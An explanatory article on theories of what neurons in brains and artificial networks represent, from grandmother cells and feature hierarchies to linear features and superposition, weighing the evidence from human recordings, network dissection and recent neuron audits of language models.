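# Theories of what neural networks represent, from grandmother cells to linear features, and how they have held up

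## Four theories and the terms they use

A neural network, whether in a brain or on a computer, consists of many simple elements that pass signals to one another. Theories of neural representation describe how the activity of those elements corresponds to things in the world, such as an edge, a face, a word or the French language. Four have been popular since the late 1960s. According to the grandmother cell theory, one cell stands for one thing. The feature hierarchy is a theory of vision in which early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts and late layers detect whole objects. In word-vector arithmetic, each word is a list of numbers, and a relation between words, such as male to female, is a fixed step from one list to another. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the most recent of the four, a network represents properties as directions in a space with one axis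 per neuron.

### Neurons, activations and directions

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually applies a simple function to the sum (such as setting negative values to zero), and outputs a single number. That number is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons come in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and "activation" also means the whole list of numbers that one layer outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what a neuron in the middle of the network should represent, so people need theories about it. In brains, the closest thing to an activation is how fast a cell fires.

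A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as "curve" or "French text". The example here shows how a network might represent one, using a layer of two neurons and three input sentences. The activations are made up.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First French sentence | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Second French sentence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
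| English sentence | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No cutoff on neuron 1 alone separates the French sentences, which score 6 and 2, from the English one, which scores 3. The same is true of neuron 2. But subtracting neuron 2's score from neuron 1's gives 2 for both French sentences and 0 for the English one.

That subtraction is a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Here the weights are 1 and −1, so the combined score for the first sentence is 6 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 2. The name comes from geometry. If each sentence is a point on a sheet of graph paper, with neuron 1 running across and neuron 2 running up, then the weights (1, −1) are an arrow that points right and down, and the combined score measures how far along the arrow each point lies (times the arrow's length). Real layers can have thousands of neurons, and so thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

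A single neuron is a direction too, the one with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. So a theory about what single neurons represent is a special case of a theory about directions.

Some properties have no direction. Suppose the layer outputs (2, 2) for a sentence about chess and (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 4) for four sentences about other things. With any weights, the chess sentence scores exactly midway between two of the others, so no cutoff separates it from the other four. The output still contains the information, since chess is the point in the middle, and a later layer could extract it with a more complicated computation.

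### Grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical cell that responds to one complex thing, such as one's grandmother, and to nothing else. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued that brains contain what he called gnostic units, and *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) credits him with the first explicit statement of the idea. The name "grandmother cell" comes from a later joke. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) recounts that Konorski expected single cells for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He also expected cells of each kind to be grouped in their own region of cortex, so damage to the region for faces should leave a patient unable to recognise faces in particular.

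Jerome Lettvin did not know of Konorski's proposal when he told his MIT students a tall tale about a neurosurgeon in about 1969. (Gross's abstract gives 1967, but the tale features the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, which came out in 1969.) The surgeon finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears from behind, upside down, stuffed or in caricature, and destroys them all in Portnoy's brain. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is but cannot remember his own. He remembers a red dress that moved around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells, and the name stuck. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes the tale as a joke that became a metaphor.

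The figure of 18,000 is consistent with Gross's definition, under which a brain may hold many cells for the same grandmother, all with the same responses, so losing one or two might do no harm. The version with exactly one neuron per concept is the easiest to attack, and Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* describes it as an extreme way of thinking about the theory.

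Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, took a less extreme position than Lettvin's surgeon. His paper *Single Units and Sensation* (Barlow, 1972) put forward a "neuron doctrine" of five dogmas. The fourth, which matters most here, is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few cells among a very large number of high-level ones, each corresponding to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolises. The fifth is that rapid firing in such a cell means high certainty that the pattern is present. Barlow thought a whole percept varies in too many ways at once for one cell to represent it, so he proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells. He chose the name in response to William James's single "pontifical" cell, because there are more cardinals than popes. On this view, several cells together would represent a grandmother, and each would still have its own meaning.

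Barlow also held that describing what single cells do and how they influence one another is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. The vision scientist David Marr disagreed, in a passage that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. Marr accepted that nothing else in the brain observes what the cells do, but he objected that a full record of the cells would leave out what the system is computing.

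In the strong version of the grandmother cell theory, everything a person can recognise has its own cell, or its own set of interchangeable cells, that responds to nothing else. In the weak version, some cells work this way for some familiar things. Bowers defends a version of the weak theory in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He argues that a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person, that it may respond less strongly to similar categories, and that a person identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. He complains that critics keep refuting a theory in which every possible face has its own cell, which he thinks nobody ever held.

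Bowers's critics reasonably ask what counts as one thing. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, regard this as the deepest difficulty for the theory. One of their examples is a particular tulip on McClelland's dining room table. Bowers answers that the tulip needs its own neuron only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips; otherwise a general tulip neuron will do. Coltheart, in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, reserves the term "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds to one particular object, so he would not apply it to a general tulip neuron. He uses Konorski's term, "gnostic unit", for a unit that responds to every member of a category.

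The evidence that would count against the theory depends on whose version is being tested. If a cell that seemed to respond to only one face fired just as strongly at a lighthouse, that would count against the claim about that cell. Confirming that a cell responds to only one stimulus is harder because, as Plaut and McClelland point out, researchers would have to test it with every possible stimulus. A failed search cannot refute the weak version, since such a cell might still exist. If recognition depends on dedicated cells, one might also expect brain damage to occasionally leave a patient unable to recognise one highly familiar object but still able to recognise the rest. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* uses reports of such losses, or the lack of them, as evidence on whether the cells have any causal role.

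### From edges to objects

Konorski extended a sequence that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had begun to find in the visual system of cats. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), they remarked that the patterns of light that work best on cells at one level of the visual pathway may not work best at the next. In a longer study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they sorted 303 cortical cells by receptive field, the region of the retina over which light can influence a cell's firing.

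Cells earlier in the pathway have round receptive fields with an opposing centre and surround. In the cortex, Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 cells as "simple". Their receptive fields are divided into parallel strips with straight boundaries, and light increases firing in some strips and suppresses it in others. The best stimulus is therefore a slit, bar or edge at a particular angle, and for many of these cells, turning it by more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly. The other 70 cells were "complex". One of them responded to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in its field, but not to spots of light. The sequence therefore runs from a spot, to a line at a given angle and place, to a line at that angle anywhere nearby. In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel added "hypercomplex" cells, which are even more selective, and ended that paper, as Gross quotes it, by saying that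 "how far such analysis can be carried is anyone's guess". Konorski guessed that the sequence continues all the way up to faces.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the sequence into a working computer simulation. His network alternates two kinds of layer. The first kind contains S-cells, named after simple cells, which each detect one feature in one place. S-cells are arranged in sheets, and all the cells in a sheet have the same weights, so a sheet detects the same feature everywhere in the image. The second kind contains C-cells. Each C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small patch of a sheet responds strongly, so it keeps responding when the feature shifts a little. The next S-layer detects arrangements of the features the C-cells respond to, over a wider area. This pattern repeats until each C-cell in the last layer receives input from the whole image.

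Fukushima trained the network without labels by repeatedly showing it a set of patterns. Each time, he strengthened the connections of the S-cells with the largest outputs in their neighbourhoods, at most one per sheet, and made the same change to the other cells in that sheet. By the end, each pattern activated only one C-cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other pattern. His diagram of the corresponding stages in the brain ends with a "grandmother cell". At this point the hierarchy and the grandmother cell were parts of a single theory, in which the stages of the hierarchy led to the grandmother cell.

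Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's model "does not hold in its original form". Some signals, for example, skip the simple cells and go straight to the complex ones. He kept the hierarchy because it might still describe the main stream of information.

Convolutional networks, which learn from labelled images, are also built from sheets of neurons with shared weights. In 2012 one of them won ImageNet, the leading image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. Introductions to the field soon settled on a standard description of these networks, in which the first layer detects edges, the next ones corners and simple textures, later ones eyes or wheels, and the last ones faces or cars.

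In the strong version of the feature hierarchy, the neurons in each layer combine the detectors of the layer before, and the network recognises a car because it has found the parts of a car in the right arrangement. The weak version is only that deeper neurons tend to respond to more complicated patterns and depend less on where those patterns appear in the image. If a network still recognised cars after their parts were scrambled, or relied on surface texture and ignored shape, that would refute the strong version but not the weak one. Refuting the weak version would require evidence that the patterns neurons respond to stop getting more complicated with depth.

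### Word-vector arithmetic

The third theory comes from work on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A network learns it from the words that occur nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that differences between word vectors can carry meaning. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write the famous example as king − queen ≈ man − woman, which can be rearranged as king − man + woman ≈ queen.

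Suppose each word is a vector of two numbers, with invented values of (7, 2) for king, (3, 1) for man and (3, 6) for woman. King minus man is (4, 1), and adding woman gives (7, 7). If queen is at (7, 6) and no other word is closer to (7, 7), the answer is queen. (Real tests usually measure closeness by the angle between two vectors.) The step from man to woman is (0, 5), and the theory is that roughly the same step leads from king to queen and from uncle to aunt. Such a step is a direction, as in the French example above, but it connects two words instead of sorting sentences.

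The strong version of the theory is that every relation between words is a single step shared by all its pairs, with one step for all capitals, another for all plurals and another for all opposites. The weak version is that some relations work this way. A relation whose pairs share no common step would refute the strong version. The weak version could be wrong even when the arithmetic gives the right answers, because those answers might have another cause. For example, if "queen" was already the nearest word to "king", then subtracting "man" and adding "woman" did very little.

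### Features as directions

The idea that a network might spread a concept over many neurons is older than word vectors, and in the 1980s it was the main rival to the idea that each thing has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, used the term local representation for the scheme with one computing element for each entity. They granted that it is easy to understand and implement, and thought this had led many people to assume it was the best way to use parallel hardware. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns. In Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, the entities are concepts and the network learns the patterns itself. Part of the appeal is capacity, since ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten things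 if each thing has its own neuron, but up to 1,024 if each pattern represents a different thing.

Whether a representation is local or distributed depends on what it is taken to represent. Plaut and McClelland explain this with an early model of reading that has a layer of units for letters and, above it, a layer of units for words. The word "time" activates four letter units, and many other words activate some of the same units. The letter layer is therefore local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words.

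Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist from the same circle, held that patterns of activity represent concepts. One can describe a layer neuron by neuron or pattern by pattern, much as one can draw the same map with different axes. He was not especially concerned with what single neurons mean. According to Plaut and McClelland, he thought the approach did not depend on whether anyone could interpret a network's internal representations.

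A representation can be distributed without its features being directions. The chess sentence above, for example, has a distributed representation but no direction. The stronger claim that features are directions became popular in 2022 through Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Lee and colleagues give that group's formulation as "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". Elhage's group also proposed that a network can hold more features than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions, which they called superposition. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" goes back at least to 1976, when psychologists used it for the idea of a mental number line.

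That sentence could refer to all features or only some. In 2024 Lewis Smith introduced the now-standard terms for these two readings. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version says that some are. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. Lee and colleagues remark that the weak version is harder to handle, because no number of failures rules out a success somewhere else, and they doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Successes are also hard to combine into general evidence, because each concerns one feature in one network, and developers keep replacing the networks. Studies of the "same" feature may also define it differently. One team studied gender as whatever turns "king" into "queen", and another studied it as bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues propose always stating the model, the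 place inside it, the definition of the feature and the test data before asking whether the representation is linear.

### Verdicts and kinds of evidence

A theory has held up if its original claim still stands. Evidence has narrowed it if the claim stands for fewer cases than first claimed, and has refuted it if the claim fails. The outcome therefore depends on what proponents first claimed. If they first claim that all features are directions and later claim only that most are, the theory has narrowed. But if Bowers is right that serious proponents of grandmother cells only ever meant some cells and familiar things, then the failure of a version that covers all possible faces does not narrow their theory.

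The evidence is easier to judge by method than by theory, because the same theory has often passed one kind of test and failed another. In the reading model, for example, the unit for "blue" responds a little to "blur", so a researcher who only recorded activity might conclude that the two words share units. But removing the unit for "time" makes the model lose only that word, which suggests one unit per word. Both observations are correct. Plaut and McClelland distinguish the activity that an input evokes from the knowledge in the connections. Lee and colleagues similarly separate several versions of the claim that a concept is a direction. One version is that a linear probe (a small model that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations) can detect the concept, and another is that adding a direction to the activations changes the concept. A network could pass the first test and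 fail the second if a layer contained information that later layers never use.

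## Recording which inputs make a neuron fire

One way to find out what a neuron represents is to show the brain or network many inputs, record how strongly the neuron responds to each, and look for what the inputs with the strongest responses have in common. Hubel and Wiesel discovered simple cells this way, by showing slits of light to anaesthetised cats. The method is much easier to use on artificial networks, because researchers can read every activation. A researcher can run a million photographs through a network, sort them by one neuron's activation, look at the top twenty and give the neuron a label such as "dog faces".

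If the label "dog face" is right, the neuron should fire for dog faces in general and not for other things. Researchers can check this by measuring the hit rate, which is the share of dog faces that push the neuron past some cutoff, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other images that do. The twenty images that activate the neuron most can't establish either rate, because the neuron might fail to fire for most dog faces, or might also fire a little less strongly for thousands of teapots.

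### Recordings from people

Surgeons sometimes place thin electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and many of these patients agree to look at pictures during their hospital stay. For *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight such patients, with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In the first session, the team showed about 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. In the second, they showed several more pictures of whatever had produced a response.

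The electrodes recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a few neighbouring cells that the team could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to quite different pictures of the same person or thing. One cell fired for various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for about 80 other pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A face and a written name share no shape or colour, so this cell was responding to something more abstract than an image.

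Lettvin's surgeon would have recognised these cells, but Quian Quiroga's team warned against calling them grandmother cells. Some of them responded to more than one person or object. The team also pointed out how lucky they would have had to be. Suppose each cell responded to exactly one of 10,000 things that a patient knows. A set of 90 pictures would then draw a response from about 0.9% of cells, whereas about 13% of the recorded signals responded to something. (The comparison is rough, since some signals came from several cells and the team favoured pictures that the patients would know.)

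Plaut and McClelland cite a 2008 estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that a familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 cells in the medial temporal lobe, or some two million of its roughly one billion cells. The same group estimated that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 different things, which is half a percent of the 10,000 to 30,000 things a person might be able to recognise. The estimate may be too high, since familiar pictures get more responses than unfamiliar ones and electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

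Bowers nevertheless saw the recordings as support for one-cell codes. He argued that a cell can respond to several things while coding for only one, much as the word unit for "blue" in the reading model responds a little to "blur". He also suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland show that this cannot be right, because the underlying analysis estimated that a cell responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct things. If each cell responded to exactly one thing, even the lowest figure, 0.2% or one in 500, would mean that the patient's world contained only 500 distinct things.

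Resemblance is also a poor explanation for why a single cell responds to two different things. One cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, who look nothing alike but appear in the same films. The cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston fired in a later session for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, although the similarity of their faces could explain that case.

Bowers also argues that dedicated cells help a network keep several things in mind at once. If two things are represented by distributed patterns, the patterns may blend into one that fits other pairs equally well. Suppose cat activates cells 1 and 2, dog 3 and 4, fox 1 and 3, and owl 2 and 4. Cat and dog together then activate all four cells, as do fox and owl. Giving each animal its own cell avoids this confusion. In 2014 Bowers and colleagues reported that artificial networks trained to hold several words in memory at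 once did learn units for single words. This gives a reason why a brain might use such cells, at least where it has to keep several things apart, but it doesn't show that brains do.

Plaut and McClelland also doubted that the recordings were relevant to Bowers's theory, which concerns how people visually recognise words, faces and objects. Many of his most striking examples came from the hippocampus, where representations are thought to be unusually sparse. Recordings more directly related to visual recognition were less impressive. Of 850 cells that Young and Yamane tested in the temporal lobe, one responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Without systematic changes to the face, nobody could tell whether the cell responded to the whole face or to a detail that the other 26 lacked.

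Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, went further than Bowers and argued that there is no evidence for distributed representation in the brain. He calls a code localist if one can interpret a cell's activity on its own, which includes edge cells, direction-of-motion cells and cells for whole categories. Sparse codes in which each cell responds to several things are common, but Roy does not count them as distributed because he treats dense activity, with many cells active for each thing, as essential to a distributed representation. Plaut and McClelland had already rejected that definition, saying that their approach does not specify how many units should be active. Some of Roy's own evidence also counts against grandmother cells. He quotes the neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka, who found cells in monkeys that respond to star-like shapes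 and concluded that most cells in the same region represent features of objects, so that representing a whole object takes several of them.

More recent human recordings suggest how a cell can come to respond to several things. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, found cells that responded to a person and then showed the patient composite pictures of that person at a landmark. After a few exposures, some of the cells also began to fire when the landmark was shown alone. In *Pronouns Reactivate Conceptual Representations in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2024), Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that cells that responded to a person also responded to "he" or "she" when the pronoun referred to that person. Highly selective cells exist, as Konorski predicted, but the claim that they respond to nothing else has held up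 much less well. Their responses seem to follow what the patient has learned to associate.

### Face neurons and object detectors

In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford looked for grandmother neurons in an artificial neural network. In *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a nine-layer network on ten million unlabeled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network learned to compress each image and reconstruct it, and training took three days on 1,000 computers. The team then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They tried 20 activation cutoffs for each neuron and kept the best one.

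The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. A detector that always answers "no face" would get 64.8%, but the same network before training is a more useful baseline, and its best neuron scored 67%. Training had therefore produced a better face detector, even though no one had told the network what a face was. Other neurons reached about 75% for cats and 77% for human bodies on similar tests. Still, a neuron that gets almost one image in five wrong is far less reliable than Lettvin's mother cells were supposed to be.

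Other researchers used measures that make neurons look more selective. One is precision, the share of a neuron's top images that belong to a single category. Another takes the neuron's average activation for the category that activates it most, subtracts its average for everything else, and divides by the sum of the two. The highest possible score is 1 if the neuron's activations are never negative. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show butterflies, and that a neuron outputs 5 for ten of the butterflies, 0 for the other forty, and an average of 0.05 for the remaining images. If its ten top images are all butterflies, its precision on them is 100%. Its average for butterflies is 1, so the second measure is about 0.9. Both scores are high even though the neuron doesn't respond to 40 of the 50 butterflies.

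Ella Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, compared such measures in *Are There Any "Object Detectors" in the Hidden Layers of CNNs Trained to Identify Objects or Scenes?* (2020). They began with AlexNet, which won ImageNet in 2012. Precision and the difference in averages made its neurons look far more selective than hit rates and false-alarm rates did. The most selective neurons missed many members of their favourite category, fired for many other images, or both. The team found the same problem in two other networks, where earlier papers had described particular neurons as object detectors. Bowers co-wrote the paper even though he had more reason than most to hope for a grandmother neuron. The result is strong evidence against the strong theory for image networks of that period, but it doesn't rule out that those neurons detect something we have no word for.

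A year later, a group at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions, and found neurons that looked much more like Quian Quiroga's cells. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes one that fires for photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider", and compares it directly with the Halle Berry cell. For a neuron that responded to Donald Trump, the group also sorted examples from across its whole range of activation. The highest activations came mostly from pictures of Trump himself. Political text and people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron less strongly. Someone who looked at only one part of this range would have misjudged what the neuron responds to.

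### Neurons against random directions

All of this work assumes that a single neuron is a sensible unit to study. Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned that in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They collected the images that most activated one neuron, then the images that scored highest along a random direction, which is a sum of the neurons' activations with random weights. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, both in small networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single neurons are no more meaningful than random directions.

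But they judged the themes by eye, which is a weakness because people are very good at finding a theme in eight pictures. Similar images also tend to have similar activations in a late layer, so the top images along almost any direction will resemble one another somewhat.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured which concepts each neuron detected instead of judging by eye. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the outlines. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered together. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold.

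Bau's team then rotated the axes of a layer in AlexNet at random, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. Rotation destroys no information, and a later layer could undo it. The number of detectors fell by roughly 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if Szegedy's group had been right that single neurons are nothing special.

So neurons in this network line up with human concepts better than random directions do. A plausible reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which makes the axes different from other directions. However, a random direction might represent a property that nobody had outlined, and it would then score nothing. The comparison also doesn't show that neurons are the best directions, since a particular mixture of neurons could match a concept better than any single neuron does.

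The sentiment neuron looked like a very clear case of one neuron representing one thing. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels marking the reviews as positive or negative. One unit still tracked sentiment so well that a cutoff on its value alone correctly classified 92.3% of a standard set of film reviews, compared with 92.9% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

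Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the 2017 result in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. When they removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, the classifier did almost as well, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The 2017 result holds to the extent that the neuron does track sentiment, but many other neurons in combination do too, and ranking inputs by one neuron's activation could not have revealed them.

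What a neuron seems to represent can depend on which inputs are used to test it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language network from Google. They took sentences from several collections, including Wikipedia, books and Quora questions, ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron, and looked for a pattern in the top sentences. A neuron often seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. Random directions also seemed to represent concepts, as they had for Szegedy's group.

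Their explanation was that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The top sentences are just the highest-scoring ones in that slice, and they resemble one another partly because they are close together in the network's activation space. The obvious precaution is to test a label on a second collection. The result may not extend to MLP neurons, the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which apply a function to each number separately, as AlexNet's neurons do. The "neurons" in this study were instead the individual numbers in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

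### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known example of a neuron that fires for unrelated things is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020). It responded most strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The team considered whether these share some subtle property and decided that they do not. Images they generated to activate the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car bonnets, so they called the neuron polysemantic.

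"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggested why a network would use one neuron for several unrelated things. A cat face and a car front seldom appear at the same spot in a picture, so one neuron can respond to both without much confusion, and later layers can use other neurons to distinguish them. The paper also described what looked like an example of this process in another part of the network. One layer had a neuron that detected cars and little else, and in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. The paper called this superposition. The proposal became popular, and much of the field turned from studying single neurons to methods for separating the mixed features, chiefly sparse autoencoders.

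Cammarata, who co-wrote the earlier work, took most of it back in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the classic examples "were errors too" and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. By then he had left OpenAI for Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Outside that essay, the fullest account of his current view of neuron 55 is *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!") by the journalist Gao Yunyi (高, 2026). According to Gao, Cammarata's team found that the neuron detects a V shape. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering nose of a car, and the V of water that a fireboat sprays. Round faces, balls and wheels push it towards negative values.

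Cammarata blames the old tools for the mistake. The 2020 team relied partly on images that a program adjusts to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training pictures contain many cats and dogs, the program tended to produce whiskers and fur, and researchers took these to be the important part of the image. His new version generates images that activate the network much as real photographs do. He also looks at what lowers the neuron's activation, not only what raises it.

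The best evidence that the neuron detects V shapes is its response to the flames and the fireboat, which a neuron for cats and cars wouldn't be expected to respond to. But as with the earlier reading, someone looked at strong responses and named what they had in common. Gale's measures would give a firmer answer by showing what share of V shapes activate the neuron and what share of the images that activate it contain a V. It would also help to write down the label before looking at the test images.

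InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero before passing them on, so the next layer receives the same zero whether a ball drives the neuron far below zero or a blank wall leaves it slightly below. The neuron's negative responses to round things may help a researcher guess what it computes, but the rest of the network cannot use them.

Gao reports a similar revision for the "dog" neurons that seemed to hide the car. In the new account, they detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Dogs in photographs often fit that description, and so does a car seen from the front. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the supposed hidden combination. He had seen only one circuit of this kind, the one in the 2020 article, and knows of no other published example. This is perhaps his most damaging remark, because an influential theory had rested partly on that single case.

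He also tried to force superposition to appear. The team took a layer of InceptionV1 with 480 neurons, cut it to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Gao writes that each of the ten had a clear and broader job. One neuron for curves and loops, for example, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. If networks combine unrelated things when they run short of neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a confusing mix. In another experiment, Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but adopted newer design features that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the original's last layer, but he puts the share at 99–100% in the new version.

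These results show that a network of this size can do the task with neurons that people find easy to name. They are weaker evidence about what the original network was doing, since the redesigned one learned different neurons. Someone also still has to judge whether the things a broad neuron responds to are related, and here a team with its own thesis made that judgement.

### An audit of a language model

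Cammarata makes the same case for language models, in which earlier studies had found few interpretable neurons. He recalls that in 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. Also in 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do a single main job, often with minor side jobs close to it. About 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the other 2–4%.

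A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines it. Each MLP neuron in Qwen3 computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and outputs

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*.

SiLU(*g*) is near zero when *g* is very negative and close to *g* when *g* is large. With *g* = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if *u* = 2 and about −5.7 if *u* = −2. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. For example, the activation might be positive on legal language and negative on recipes.

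A high percentage is easier to reach by counting poles than by counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons may have two jobs in total, though in practice many neurons may make little use of one pole. The audit therefore gives less support to the theory that one neuron stands for one thing than the 90% suggests.

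The contrast with 1.7% is also hard to interpret. In the OpenAI project, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score depended on how accurate the predictions were. The new audit counts main jobs instead. The models, the tools and the question all changed between 2023 and 2026, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each change contributed to the difference.

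Cammarata acknowledges that his number is imprecise. It depends partly on whether one counts a neuron's weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, fires strongly on text about the ship and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. The number also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Some apparent extra jobs came from a flaw in the tool, which used only the text before the current word and so missed that the *Titanic* neuron often fires when "boat" is about to come next. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons, judged by their strong activations, were not arbitrary mixtures. He says he would have left out the overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

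He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects, then to inputs related to the new ones. In his example, a neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron, and not these steps, might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

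Recursive generalization is an alternative to superposition because the two theories predict different things about training. Superposition predicts that the second thing a neuron responds to will be mostly arbitrary, as long as it seldom appears together with the first. If recursive generalization is right, the neuron's new responses should start close to the original one and spread from there. Researchers can test this with copies of a network saved at different stages of training. But a path can link almost any two things if any step is allowed. In an example Gao relays, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers ends up responding to dogs, by way of animals that live in flower fields. A fair test would need to measure how often equally short paths connect randomly chosen pairs.

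### Replies to Cammarata

The essay drew a lot of attention. Gao quotes an OpenAI researcher calling it an important moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

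Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several of their replies, which MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

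Cammarata partly agrees with Potts, since he calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because one can put a fair label on most neurons in a model and still have very little idea how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Combinations mattered a good deal for the sentiment neuron.

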